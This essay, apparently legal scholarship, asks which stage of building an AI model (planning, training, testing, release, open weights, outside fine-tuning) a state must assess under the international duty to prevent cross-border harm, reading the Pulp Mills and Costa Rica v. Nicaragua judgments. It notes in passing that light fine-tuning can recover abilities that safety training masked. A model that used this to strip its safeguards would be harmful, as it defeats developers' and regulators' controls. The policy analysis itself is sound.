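# Which Stage of AI Development Must Be Assessed: Training, Fine-Tuning or Deployment

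## How an AI model is made, and what a prior assessment is

Under international law, a state must ensure that an industrial project is assessed before it goes ahead if the project may do significant harm in another country. The International Court of Justice recognised this requirement in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on the river that divides them. The rule is easy to apply to a pulp mill because it is clear what the project is and roughly when it begins. Uruguay authorised one of the mills in 2005, and *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) reports that it began producing pulp in November 2007. An AI model has no such clear starting point. Its developer plans it, trains it in several rounds, tests it, uses it in-house and sells it. Others may then alter it, and risk to other countries can arise at most of these steps. If the assessment must come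 before "the project", lawyers first need to determine which step or series of steps counts as the project.

### Training, compute and Model M

The AI models discussed here are very long lists of numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights determine how a fairly short program turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Software sets the weights automatically in a process called training. It runs examples through the model, measures how far the output falls short, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, and repeats this until the developer stops it.

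Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts the training text, and then by six. Developers can work out the figure before training starts, which makes it a convenient threshold for lawmakers. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

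Model M is an invented example. A company pretrains it with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the compute needed to train a model with two trillion parameters on 42 trillion tokens. The company then applies reinforcement learning, uses the model internally, sells access to it as an online service and later publishes the weights. An outsider downloads the weights and trains the model a little further with 10^21 FLOP, or 1/500,000 of the pretraining compute. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic assumption, pretraining would take 100,000 chips about 145 days, and the outsider's training would take 64 of the same chips about eleven hours.

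### From the plan to the stranger's copy

Work on Model M begins when the company's leadership sets a budget and reserves the computers, often long before the training run starts. At the end of this stage the company has a contract, perhaps a new data centre, and a training plan that may well change, but no model. Cancelling would cost only money. Some study of risk is already possible, though. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of large developers, describes how research and assessment staff try to identify the planned runs that may bring a jump in ability. They look at the expected compute, design improvements that get more out of the same compute, the kinds of input the model will handle, and whether the company intends it for a major launch. Some companies let models below a certain FLOP figure skip the closer tests,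 unless the models are specialised, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Where staff expect something well beyond current models, they may think through the possible dangers in advance and recommend changes to the training data.

Pretraining is the large first run, in which the model develops general abilities by learning to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The company's research leads decide when to launch the run and whether to continue it. The run produces a file of weights that can do things no one explicitly programmed, and in that sense the model comes into being at this step. The research leads can undo the step by deleting the file, provided no copy has left the company. The Frontier Model Forum counts theft of the weights during training among the ways in which a model could pose a risk before any release. It is also hard to know what the model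 can do. Staff can measure how well the half-trained model predicts scientific text, but they may learn little from an ordinary benchmark at this stage, and nobody can yet extrapolate reliably from an early snapshot to the finished model.

The same developer then does post-training. Part of this teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights according to how well it scores. Post-training often extends what a model can do, and the Frontier Model Forum has developers screen post-training runs, as well as pretraining runs, for large jumps in ability. Refusals partly hide abilities that remain in the weights, so some testers keep a version of the model with fewer refusals. The post-training team makes most of the decisions at this stage. Post-training is the easiest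 change to the weights to reverse, because the developer keeps the earlier file and can go back to it.

Testing produces evidence about a model without changing its released weights. Most large developers assign testing to a team separate from the one that builds the model. Automated comparisons with older models take days. Developers also work with outside experts to examine more closely whether a model has a skill that would remove an obstacle to serious harm, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Someone senior then decides whether to deploy the model or continue training it, a choice the Frontier Model Forum calls a "go/no-go" decision. Testing leaves nothing to undo unless the test itself causes damage, which is possible with models that can take unanticipated actions even in controlled settings.

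The developer alone decides whether to use a model internally, and people outside the company may never hear of it. Internal use need not change the model's weights, but it puts the model to work on real systems with some of the permissions of the staff who use it. A manager can withdraw the model's access in minutes, but the code it has written and the research it has sped up remain. Developers may add safeguards before internal use begins, or restrict a model that has shown a large jump in capability to the teams that need it.

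When a developer releases a model through a hosted service, customers send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back, while the weights stay on those computers. The company's leadership chooses the release date, although there is often more than one, since trusted partners and hired testers may get access while in-house testing continues. After release, a large number of people can use the model's abilities. The developer can still limit the number of requests, block a type of use or switch the service off, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that being able to modify a deployment quickly helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, and much less with a sudden, severe one.

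The company loses that control once it publishes the weights. This decision is also the company's, and it only has to make it once. Anyone can then download the weights, copy them, run them on private machines and pass them on. The company can take down its own download page, but it cannot recall the copies, see how people use them or fix faults in them. Users also keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities, so months later the copies may be able to do things the model could not do at launch.

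Someone the developer has probably never met carries out the last step, downstream fine-tuning. By the rule of thumb above, this person's 10^21 FLOP on Model M covers around 83 million tokens, about the length of six hundred books. The result is a second model with nearly the same parameters as the first, though it may behave quite differently. Basic fine-tuning is enough to recover abilities that the developer's safety training had masked. The person who fine-tuned the model can delete the new version, but neither the developer nor any government can be sure that they have done so.

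In practice, these stages overlap. Staff may use a model while others are still testing it, and developers continue post-training after release and publish the result under a slightly different name.

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The legal side of the problem comes from customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them (state practice) and do so in the belief that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). A state can be bound by them without signing a treaty. For example, Mayer (2026) notes in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* that customary duties on climate continue to bind the United States after its decision to leave the Paris Agreement again.

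One such rule is the duty to prevent significant harm to other states, which developed around factories, rivers and pollution. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, a tribunal held in 1941 that Canada was responsible for fumes from a smelter that were damaging land in the state of Washington. The pulp mills case concerned a shared river. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice applied the duty to the whole climate system, rejecting some states' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another. The most detailed statement of the duty is a set of nineteen articles with a commentary by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of jurists that drafts and restates international law. The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly merely took note of them, but Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary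 Harm from Hazardous Activities*, considers that court decisions have since confirmed their main components as customary law. Pemmaraju led the last years of the drafting and is not a neutral judge of its success, though the Court's own opinions also point to that conclusion. The articles cover only harm that arises through an activity's physical consequences, and it is unsettled whether the customary duty covers AI at all.

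"Significant" is a fairly low threshold. The International Law Commission defines it as more than detectable, but not necessarily "serious" or "substantial". Probability and size of harm are considered together, so a small chance of disaster qualifies, as does a high chance of lesser harm. Failing to notice the danger does not excuse a company or government, because the test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known.

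The duty falls on the state of origin, the state on whose territory or under whose control the risky activity takes place. It is a duty of due diligence, which means the state must take the measures a responsible government would take, but does not guarantee that no harm will occur. For example, when a chemical accident on the Rhine in 1986 carried pollution from the Swiss company Sandoz into Germany, the Swiss government acknowledged its own failure to regulate the industry adequately. A state owes more care when the hazard is greater or when it has more means, and the care required changes as technology does. Inadequate domestic law does not excuse a state from this duty. In the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration, Britain defined due diligence as the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns, and the tribunal objected that a state must amend its laws when they are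 insufficient.

Due diligence includes procedural duties, and their order matters. Under the Commission's articles, the state of origin must require its prior authorization for any activity that carries a risk of significant cross-border harm. Authorization means permission from a government authority, in whatever form the state chooses. It is also required for a major change to an activity, meaning one that may increase the risk or alter its nature or scope. Before deciding, the state must have a prior assessment, which is a study of the harm the activity might do to people, property and the environment in other states. In environmental law this is the environmental impact assessment. The company proposing the activity normally writes the assessment, and the state is responsible for the conclusions of the authority that reviews it. For private companies, the state's task is to set up the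 rules and apply them. It need not run the activity or supervise its daily operation.

International law leaves the content of the assessment largely to each state. The 1991 Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context is more specific than most treaties and lists nine items. These include the alternatives to the activity (doing nothing is one), the methods and assumptions behind the predictions, and the gaps in knowledge that the assessors found. Assessors would have many such gaps to report for a model that nobody has yet trained.

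The assessed project is the set of steps that one assessment must cover together. For Model M, it might be the pretraining run alone, or everything from the reservation of the computers to the stranger's eleven hours. The choice affects timing. If an assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the International Law Commission would have the state of origin notify the states likely to be harmed and wait up to six months for their replies before making its decision. Those states would have no veto. Model M's pretraining takes about 145 days, so if the company began the run on the day its government sent the notice, it could have the finished weights before the other states' time to reply had run out.

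## What Pulp Mills decided about timing and the limits of a project

The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) runs to 282 paragraphs, but only a handful state law that binds countries in general. As Payne pointed out two days after the ruling, most of the others apply the Statute of the River Uruguay, a treaty that Argentina and Uruguay signed in 1975 to manage the river together. The detailed rulings on when Uruguay had to act and which works belonged to one project rest mainly on that treaty. Only the general rule could apply to an AI developer's government, and it is short and leaves much undecided.

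### Two mills and a string of permits

The treaty created a joint river commission and a procedure with time limits. A state that plans works liable to affect navigation, the river's regime or its water quality must first inform the commission, which has 30 days to form a preliminary view on whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other state. If the commission thinks it might, or cannot decide, the planning state must notify its neighbour and provide enough technical data for the neighbour to assess the probable effects. The neighbour then has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two states have another 180 days to reach agreement, after which either may take the dispute to the Court. The procedure could therefore take 390 days for a disputed plan, or longer if the commission allowed extra time for a complex one.

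The Spanish company ENCE proposed the first mill. In July 2002 it gave Uruguay's environment agency an assessment, and ENCE representatives told the president of the river commission about the plan. The commission asked Uruguay for a copy of the assessment in October 2002 and again in April 2003, and got a summary written for the public. It asked for more in August and September. On 9 October 2003 Uruguay granted an initial environmental authorization. Uruguayan law lets the ministry do this only if the project's environmental harm stays within acceptable limits. Argentina received the assessment itself on 27 October, 18 days after the authorization, and the ministry's whole file on 7 November. ENCE stopped work in March 2006, gave up the site six months later, and never built the mill.

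Botnia, a company with a Finnish parent, applied in March 2004 to build a larger mill a few kilometres downstream. Its representatives met members of the commission informally a month later, and in November the commission asked Uruguay for further information. Uruguay sent the commission nothing about this mill before it granted the initial authorization on 14 February 2005. Argentina received the assessment file between August 2005 and January 2006. By then Uruguay had issued several more permits, because it approved the Botnia mill in pieces:

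| Date | What Uruguay authorized |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2005 | The mill and the port terminal beside it (initial environmental authorization) |
| 12 April 2005 | First phase of construction: site clearance and groundworks |
| 5 July 2005 | Construction of the port terminal and use of the river bed |
| 22 August 2005 | The chimney and the concrete foundations |
| 24 August 2006 | Opening of the port terminal |
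| 12 September 2006 | Taking river water for industrial use |
| 8 November 2007 | Opening of the mill |

The project also received other permits, including some for the waste treatment installations. An AI model is also built in stages, so the Court's handling of these permits is the part of the case most relevant to AI.

### When Uruguay had to inform, notify and wait

The two governments disagreed about how early the commission should have heard of the mills. Uruguay argued that the commission could not judge a plan until all the technical data existed, which might be after the initial authorization. Argentina thought a very early plan was enough, since the commission had only to take a preliminary view. The International Court of Justice took a position close to Argentina's. A state must inform the commission as soon as its plan is "sufficiently developed" for the commission to tell whether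 significant damage is possible. The information need not amount to a full assessment, which often takes more time and money. If the state has not informed the commission by the time the company applies for an initial authorization, it must do so before granting it.

The reasoning starts from the commission's task at that point, which was to decide whether the treaty procedure applied, not to measure the mill's effects. An AI developer's screening of a planned training run, based on expected compute and design, gives roughly this kind of information. It allows a preliminary view but falls far short of measuring what the finished model can do.

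Uruguay then had to send Argentina the full assessment before deciding on what the Court called the "environmental viability" of the plan. The Court reasoned that the neighbour should help make sure the assessment is complete, and a neighbour that receives it after the decision can only complain about the gaps. Uruguay replied that it had followed its own 1994 decree on environmental assessment. This defence failed because a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

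While the procedure ran, Uruguay was not allowed to build the mills or authorize anyone else to build them. Signing the permit would have broken the treaty even if no construction had begun. The Court thought that negotiations would be pointless if the planning state could go ahead during them. Uruguay went ahead anyway. In May 2005 the two foreign ministers had set up a technical group to resolve the dispute within 180 days, and work on the Botnia site continued while the group held its twelve meetings. Uruguay claimed that Argentina had accepted the construction by joining the group, because the press release announcing it referred to mills "that are being constructed". The Court read those words as a statement of fact and found that Argentina had not waived any of its rights.

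Argentina wanted construction to wait until the Court had ruled, but the Court found no such duty in the treaty and did not think its job was to approve or refuse industrial projects. Uruguay could therefore build "at its own risk" from 3 February 2006, when both governments had declared the talks a failure. Uruguay's breach ended on that date, more than four years before the judgment.

The risk turned out to be small. The Court had already refused to halt construction in July 2006, and Payne reports that the judges were not convinced the building work would do irreversible harm. Argentina later asked for the Botnia mill to be demolished. The Court refused that too in 2010, because Uruguay could lawfully have built the mill after the talks and because the evidence did not show that the mill had polluted the river in breach of the treaty. The judges declared by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay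 had broken the procedural rules, and they treated this declaration as a sufficient remedy. Payne remarks that it may never be realistic to expect a state to pull down a major project once it is built. Demolishing a mill is at least physically possible, but a court order to recall a model's published weights would have no hope of success.

Uruguay also argued that the commission already knew about the mills because the companies had told it well before each mill's initial authorization, ENCE in July 2002 and Botnia by the end of April 2004. The International Court of Justice held that information from companies or other non-governmental sources cannot replace the information that the state itself owes. It cited its 2008 decision in a case between Djibouti and France, where France owed Djibouti reasons for refusing legal assistance and could not rely on what Djibouti had read in the press.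 AI developers publish safety frameworks and long reports on their models, but on the Court's reasoning even thorough ones would not count as notice from the developer's government. Although the ruling interprets a treaty, the general duty to prevent cross-border harm also falls on states and not on companies, so the argument carries over fairly well.

### Foundations, river water and a port

The Court also had to decide which works belonged to the same project. It ruled very briefly on the foundations of the Botnia mill, the water the mill would take from the river and the port terminal.

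Uruguay accepted that a state must not start construction during negotiations, but argued that this did not rule out preparatory work. It admitted to building the foundations and said that this had not stopped the talks from reaching a result. Argentina answered that foundations, a chimney and a port are construction in the ordinary sense of the word. The Court agreed that preliminary work was not exempt, because it formed "an integral part of the construction of the planned mills". The judges were referring back to the site clearance as well as the concrete, so in their view even levelling the ground came too early.

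The same phrase helped Uruguay on the question of water. Argentina considered the permit of September 2006 important enough to need its own referral to the commission. Uruguay answered that taking water was an integral part of the mill project and that the treaty did not require a report on each step. The Court accepted this in a single sentence, although it tied the water to the mill's commissioning (its entry into service) and not to the project as a whole. So when a step is part of a larger project, a state cannot start it early on the ground that it is minor, but it also does not have to refer it to the commission separately.

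The port is harder to classify. It stood next to the mill, served only the mill, and required dredging and use of the river bed. Both governments agreed that it was large enough to fall under the treaty procedure, and the Court found that Uruguay should have informed the commission before authorizing it. The judges never asked whether the port was an integral part of the mill, though on any ordinary understanding it was, at least as much as the water supply.

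The dates add to the difficulty. The initial authorization of February 2005 covered the mill and the port together, and the port got a further permit in July. The judgment can be read as finding the breach in either decision. If it lay in the February authorization, Uruguay should have included the port in the information it had to send about the whole scheme. If it lay in the July permit, the port was a separate work that needed its own referral. The first reading seems better, because the Court criticises the July permit in the same sentence as the April permit for the first phase of construction, and nobody would call the first phase of a mill a separate project.

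The Court treated a different port, at Nueva Palmira, as outside the case. It did not regard the port as a facility "associated" with the mill, because it lay about 100 kilometres downstream and other businesses also used it. Argentina had not mentioned that port in its formal claims, and the judges could have left it out on that ground alone, so the exclusion is weaker evidence of how to set a project's limits. Still, distance and use by others are the closest the judgment comes to giving criteria.

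The International Court of Justice never defined "integral part", so any rule that explains these rulings has to be inferred. One possible rule is that each step is judged by its own effect on the river. That fits the ruling on the port, which involved dredging, but not the other rulings. Foundations on dry land have little effect on a river. Taking water may have a large one, and the treaty expressly applies the procedure to industrial water use that could affect the river, but the Court did not ask how much water the mill would take.

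Purpose is a better test of what belongs to a project. A step is part of the project if it has no use apart from it. Pouring a pulp mill's foundations and drawing its process water serve only to build and run the mill. The terminal beside the mill had no other user, whereas the port at Nueva Palmira had several.

Being part of the project sometimes helps the state and sometimes hinders it, probably because the procedure is meant to show the neighbour the whole project before the state commits to any part of it. So the state has to disclose all the parts together at the start and cannot begin any of them until consultation is over, but it does not have to report each one again later. Uruguay could not lay foundations during the talks because that would have started the project too soon. It did not need to report the water separately because a proper description of a pulp mill includes its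 water. The port belonged in the same description, which the commission had never received.

This fits badly with the fact that Uruguay had not made the main referral either. There was therefore no description of the mill that could have included its use of water, yet the Court still excused the separate referral. Perhaps the judges considered what a proper referral would have covered. They may also have thought that one finding of breach was enough. The judgment has only one sentence on the point, so it is hard to tell.

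Applying the purpose test to an AI model would mean determining whether a stage has any use apart from the stages that follow it. This would be more complicated than it was for the mills, because foundations serve one building, while a pretrained model can serve many products, including some that nobody has planned when training begins.

### What binds states without a river treaty

The commission, the 30-day screening and the two 180-day periods exist only under the treaty. The "integral part" rulings also interpret the treaty, so other states can borrow the reasoning but are not bound by it. The case for applying the ban on building during negotiations more widely is stronger, because the Court connected the ban with good faith, a general principle of international law, and Uruguay itself conceded that international law requires a state not to carry out a project while negotiating about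 it. However, starting early is a breach only if the state already has a duty to consult.

The Court stated the general law in paragraphs 204 and 205. A state must carry out an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant harmful effect across a border, "in particular, on a shared resource". The assessment must take place before "the implementation of a project". Once operations have started, the effects must be monitored continuously, where necessary for the whole life of the project. The Court reached this by reading the treaty's duty to protect the river in light of what states now commonly do, and it presented that practice as settled without reviewing examples.

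Five years later, the same Court removed one of the limits. In two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice (2015) explained that it had referred to industrial activities in *Pulp Mills* only because of the facts of that case, and that the principle applies to any proposed activity that may do significant harm across a border. That makes the rule easier to extend to AI, though the harm at issue was still harm to another state's environment. The Court also set out three steps. Before starting an activity, a state must find out whether it risks significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must carry out an assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the other state in good faith, where this is needed to work out how to prevent or reduce the harm. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the Court continued to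 treat assessment and notification as part of due diligence.

The 2015 judgment also shows that the duty to assess applies before construction begins. Costa Rica had begun a road of nearly 160 kilometres, over 100 of them along the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, without making an assessment. It later produced an environmental management plan in 2012, a diagnostic study in 2013 and a follow-up in 2015, and argued that these met the duty. The Court disagreed, because the studies covered damage from stretches of road already built and did not evaluate the risk of future harm. The Court added that Costa Rica would have to prepare an assessment for any further works on the road that carried a significant risk, so later phases of a project are not exempt because it is already under way. For an AI model, this means that if the state had to assess the training run, tests on the finished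 system could not replace that assessment.

Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had dredged the lower San Juan without properly assessing the cross-border effects or giving notice. The Court examined the expert evidence, found no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica, and concluded that Nicaragua had therefore had no duty to do either. Under the river treaty in Pulp Mills, by contrast, a joint commission does the initial screening, and a state must submit its plan to that commission even if it is confident that the plan is harmless.

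This difference counts against one influential reading of *Pulp Mills*. *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* (McIntyre, 2011) argues that states should now treat the duty to notify as having two stages, an early notice as soon as the authorities receive a plan and a detailed one based on the assessment. McIntyre recognises that the Court took the early stage from the treaty's Spanish text, but he sees it as part of the due diligence that every state owes. Early notice makes sense as policy, because the neighbour may know things about the likely harm that the state of origin does not. But the reading has not held up well as a statement of general law, because in the 2015 sequence the state of origin screens the activity alone, and the neighbour hears of it only if an assessment has confirmed a risk.

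The general rule is even less specific about what an assessment must contain. Under paragraph 205, each state decides the specific content in its legislation or when it authorizes the project, taking into account the project's size and nature, its likely harm and the need for due diligence. Argentina complained that the Botnia assessment had not considered other sites, but the Court was satisfied because the company had evaluated four locations in 2003 before choosing Fray Bentos. Argentina also complained that Uruguay had not properly consulted the people living nearby. The Court found no legal duty to consult them under the texts Argentina relied on, and added that Uruguay had consulted them anyway, including at a public hearing in December 2004.

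McIntyre calls this part of the ruling disappointing and fears that it could make the new requirement much less effective. He thinks the judges could have used the list of contents in the 1991 convention on cross-border assessment as a benchmark. They had some reason not to, since neither Argentina nor Uruguay had joined that convention. McIntyre expects development banks to supply the missing standards through their loan conditions. Something like this happened with the Botnia mill, where the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, commissioned its own assessment and later monitoring. An AI developer that raises its money from private investors would not be subject to a development bank's conditions.

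The Court did not define "project" or "implementation". A government that wanted to assess only the release of Model M, and not its training or internal use, could argue that the choice of stages is a matter of content, which each state decides for itself. Against this, the Court held in its 2015 judgment that a state may look to its domestic law for what an assessment contains, but not for whether it must make one, so Costa Rica could not rely on an emergency exemption in its own legislation. A government that defines the project so narrowly that it leaves out a dangerous stage has in effect exempted that stage from assessment. This reply is strong where the omitted stage could itself do significant harm abroad, because the duty applies to any activity with that potential. It is weaker where a stage is harmless alone and dangerous only through what follows, because the argument then depends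 on the "integral part" reasoning, which the Court developed for a treaty between two states.

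## Which government decision must wait for the assessment

In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice could compare Uruguay's conduct with the dates on its permits. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, the state must similarly base the authorization in Article 6 on the assessment in Article 7, so the assessment must be finished before the government decides whether to authorize the activity. Governments usually make no such decision before a company trains an AI model. The company's research leads start the run when the computers are ready.

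### No permit to train

The United States, home to many of the largest developers, does not require a permit for training. President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models in June 2026, but according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026), it only asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release. That assessment would come after training. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that officials have no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had still not published it in September.

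*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That description may be fair if companies in practice hold a model back until officials are satisfied. It could also matter legally, because the International Law Commission lets each state choose the form its authorization takes. But the licence would still be for releasing a model, not for training one. Conner adds that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a state at risk of harm could hardly judge an assessment, because it might not be allowed to see the evidence.

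A real training permit exists in the United States only as a proposal. On 23 September 2026, lawmakers presented a bill that would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Companies would need the department's permission to work on "advanced" AI, and its secretary could move the threshold as the technology improves (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would also pause advanced development until the regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Such a law would require a government decision before training, and Article 7 would apply to that decision in the ordinary way.

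The EU and China do not appear to require a training permit either. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require them to get permission to train. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for certain services offered to the public, but do not apply to models that a company only develops in-house.

So the company decides when to train Model M, but its government must ensure a prior assessment. If officials first hear of the training run when the company announces the finished model, they have made no decision that should have waited for the assessment.

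### Decisions that governments already make

Governments make other decisions that affect training, and the earliest are usually the permits for data centres and their power supply. Officials approve the building for Model M's 100,000 chips well before the training run, which leaves time for an assessment. But the permit covers a building that developers may use to train dozens of models, and the officials who approve it normally look at noise, water and emissions, not at what the models could do. Under the purpose test that best explains *Pulp Mills*, a data centre with many users is more like the port at Nueva Palmira than the terminal beside the Botnia mill. A developer that rents existing computers doesn't need a new building permit.

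Some legislators still want to control AI development through data centres. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would impose a moratorium on AI data centres until lawmakers pass legislation to protect the public from the dangers of AI. This might delay much training, but it would not give officials a particular model to assess.

The location of the data centre also affects which state owes the duty. When several states could claim jurisdiction, the International Law Commission gives priority to the state where the activity takes place, so a country that hosts a foreign company's computers would probably be the state of origin for the training done on them. That country may know little about the models. Pemmaraju recalls a similar worry after the Bhopal disaster, when gas escaped from a chemical plant in India controlled by an American company.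 A 1989 draft of the articles would have held a state accountable only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the activity. A later draft presumed that the state knew unless there was evidence to the contrary, and many developing countries objected. A host government can hardly be unaware of a data centre with 100,000 chips, but it cannot learn what the model can do from the electricity bills.

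Chip export licences have a different gap. The United States, for example, requires licences to export many advanced AI chips to China. The exporting government can limit another country's capacity to train models, but the licence does not restrict companies that train in the exporting country. The exporter also doesn't normally know which models the buyer will train, since the chips last for years.

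Some authority supports looking beyond the export itself. Foster reports in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that the International Court of Justice, in its 2025 climate opinion, expected states to assess the downstream effects of a proposed activity. In a separate declaration, Judges Bhandari and Cleveland applied this to the production, licensing and subsidy of fossil fuels, which are produced "in order to be burned". Advanced AI chips also have a fairly predictable use, so an exporting state could reasonably consider what large numbers of them make possible. However, it would be assessing a buyer's capacity to train models rather than any particular model.

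Public funding fits Article 7 better. When a government pays for a training run or lends a public supercomputer, it decides on a specific project and can refuse until it has seen an assessment. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland's reference to subsidies supports this. However, commercial developers pay for most of the largest runs themselves, so a funding condition would cover a university's model but not Model M.

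Registering developers gives the government a list of companies, which helps officials find out where risky work may be happening. But a company that has registered does not have to register again before each model, and the official who keeps the register does not judge the risk. A notice about a particular model is more useful, and the EU already requires one above a compute threshold. But a notice does not produce a decision either if the regulator does not have to respond and the company does not have to wait.

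A legislature could fix that fairly easily by making developers wait for a set period after giving notice, letting the regulator object during that period, and treating silence at the end as permission. Since states may choose the form of authorization, this should satisfy Article 6. Among the existing decisions, notice is the easiest to turn into a training permit, because it already concerns training and can come before training starts.

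### Whether a state must create a permit

One view is that a government that does not require permits for training cannot break the duty, because it has no decision to delay. Article 7 concerns decisions "in respect of the authorization of an activity". The 1992 Rio Declaration, which the International Law Commission cites in support of that article, calls for an environmental impact assessment where an activity is "subject to a decision of a competent national authority". For private activities, the state need only provide a regulatory framework.

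This last point better supports the opposite view, that having no permit system is itself a failure of due diligence, because even a state whose only duty is to set up a framework must do so. Under Article 6, the state "shall require" prior authorization, so the duty to assess an activity does not depend on whether the state has chosen to license that activity. According to the commentary, the state must therefore find out whether risky activities are taking place and take an active part in regulating them. Article 3 also requires states to keep looking for activities that carry such a risk, including ones whose danger nobody has yet properly recognised.

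The Court's 2025 climate opinion supports the same conclusion. As Foster explains, the Court held that due diligence requires a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement for the activities in question, and that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess risks. If that standard applies to AI, a government that had heard serious warnings about AI but chose not to ask what its developers were training would have trouble meeting it.

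The *Alabama* arbitration is an older parallel. A private British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship, for the Confederacy. The United States argued for "active vigilance" through "all stages of the transaction", and according to the International Law Commission, the tribunal seems to have preferred this standard to Britain's narrower definition. The case concerned wartime neutrality, not prior assessment, but it makes it harder for a government to argue that a private company needed no permission to act.

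The second view is more convincing, because under the first a state could escape the duty by regulating less or not at all. The second view requires a government to have some way to control dangerous AI development, but it does not settle whether that control must come before training or only before release. Due diligence also leaves states some choice of means. A government might argue that binding safety standards and inspections serve the same purpose as a permit, but it could not argue this for a voluntary review that it has no power to enforce.

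A government that introduced a training permit late would have to deal with existing models, because authorization under Article 6 also covers activities already under way. The state may give operators time to comply, and it decides whether they must stop while they apply. If it refuses permission, the Commission assumes that the state will stop the activity.

### The check before the full assessment

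Costa Rica built its road along the San Juan River itself, without a permit of the kind at issue in *Pulp Mills*. In its 2015 judgment, the International Court of Justice still required a prior assessment, so the duty can arise without a licence. But Costa Rica had decided to build the road, and the court placed the obligation on "the State pursuing the activity". A government does not pursue Model M merely by leaving its developer alone. Neither case deals with a private activity that needs no permit, because the private mills in *Pulp Mills* had permits and the road was a state project.

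The 2015 judgment gives more guidance on the first step, finding out whether there is a significant risk. A preliminary assessment is one way to do this. Costa Rica's lawyers told the Court that the government had made one when it decided to build. They said the works were modest, part of the road followed existing tracks, and the road could only add sediment to a river already full of it. They produced no evidence that anyone had carried out the assessment.

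The judges therefore examined the risk themselves, as it stood at the end of 2010. About half of the riverside stretch was new, and about half of the whole stretch ran within 100 metres of the water, in places within five metres. Almost a quarter of it was to cross land that had been forest, and storms or earthquakes could make erosion worse. Protected wetlands lay nearby. The Court concluded from these facts that Costa Rica should have made a full assessment.

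The International Law Commission expects risky activities to have recognisable features, such as the energy source, the distance from a border or the use of a listed hazardous substance. For a training run, the comparable facts might be the planned compute, the abilities of earlier models trained in a similar way, and the developer's protection against theft of the weights. Distance means little for a model that people can reach over the internet, but compute could serve as a rough warning sign, though it should not be the only one. The Commission refused to write a fixed list of dangerous activities because technology would soon make it out of date, and because risk depends mostly on how people use and operate a thing.

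The developer has nearly all of this information. To make the preliminary check without a permit system, a government therefore needs at least the power to demand the information, and must know about the run early enough to use that power.

Costa Rica's later studies failed because the Court wanted an assessment early enough to influence the design and construction of the road. The environmental diagnostic study came about three years after work began, when much of the design had already been built. The same reasoning applies well to AI, for example to the choice of training data. A developer can remove dangerous biological material from the data before pretraining, whereas a test on the finished model can only show what the model learned from it.

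The judges left open whether a genuine emergency could excuse or postpone an assessment, but they were sceptical of the one Costa Rica described. The road was taking years to finish and reached only part of the area it was supposed to help evacuate, and the government declared the emergency after work had started. A government that says competition with a rival country over AI leaves no time for an assessment would need better evidence than Costa Rica had.

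A state may get away with skipping the preliminary check. Brunnée's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* describes how two judges in the same case disagreed about where the duty to assess comes from. Judge Donoghue saw assessment as part of due diligence and thought that a careless state could be responsible at the planning stage even if no damage followed. Judge Dugard saw it as a separate customary rule. He feared that if it were only part of due diligence, a state could wait to see whether harm occurred and then say that it had never owed an assessment. He thought the Court had made this mistake by looking backward. On either judge's view, a government's decision not to check should be judged by the risk that was apparent when the developer planned the run, even if the run turned out to be harmless.

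The Institute of International Law, a private body of scholars that often restates the law, has since proposed wording that would suit a private training run better. Its resolution, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), requires states to ensure an assessment "prior to undertaking or permitting" activities where there are plausible indications of harm. "Undertaking" covers projects a state carries out itself, such as building a road. "Permitting" could mean either issuing a permit or allowing something to happen. On the second meaning, a government would need to ensure an assessment before a private run even if no law required its approval. The resolution also requires administrative control over private as well as public operators, which slightly favours the second meaning.

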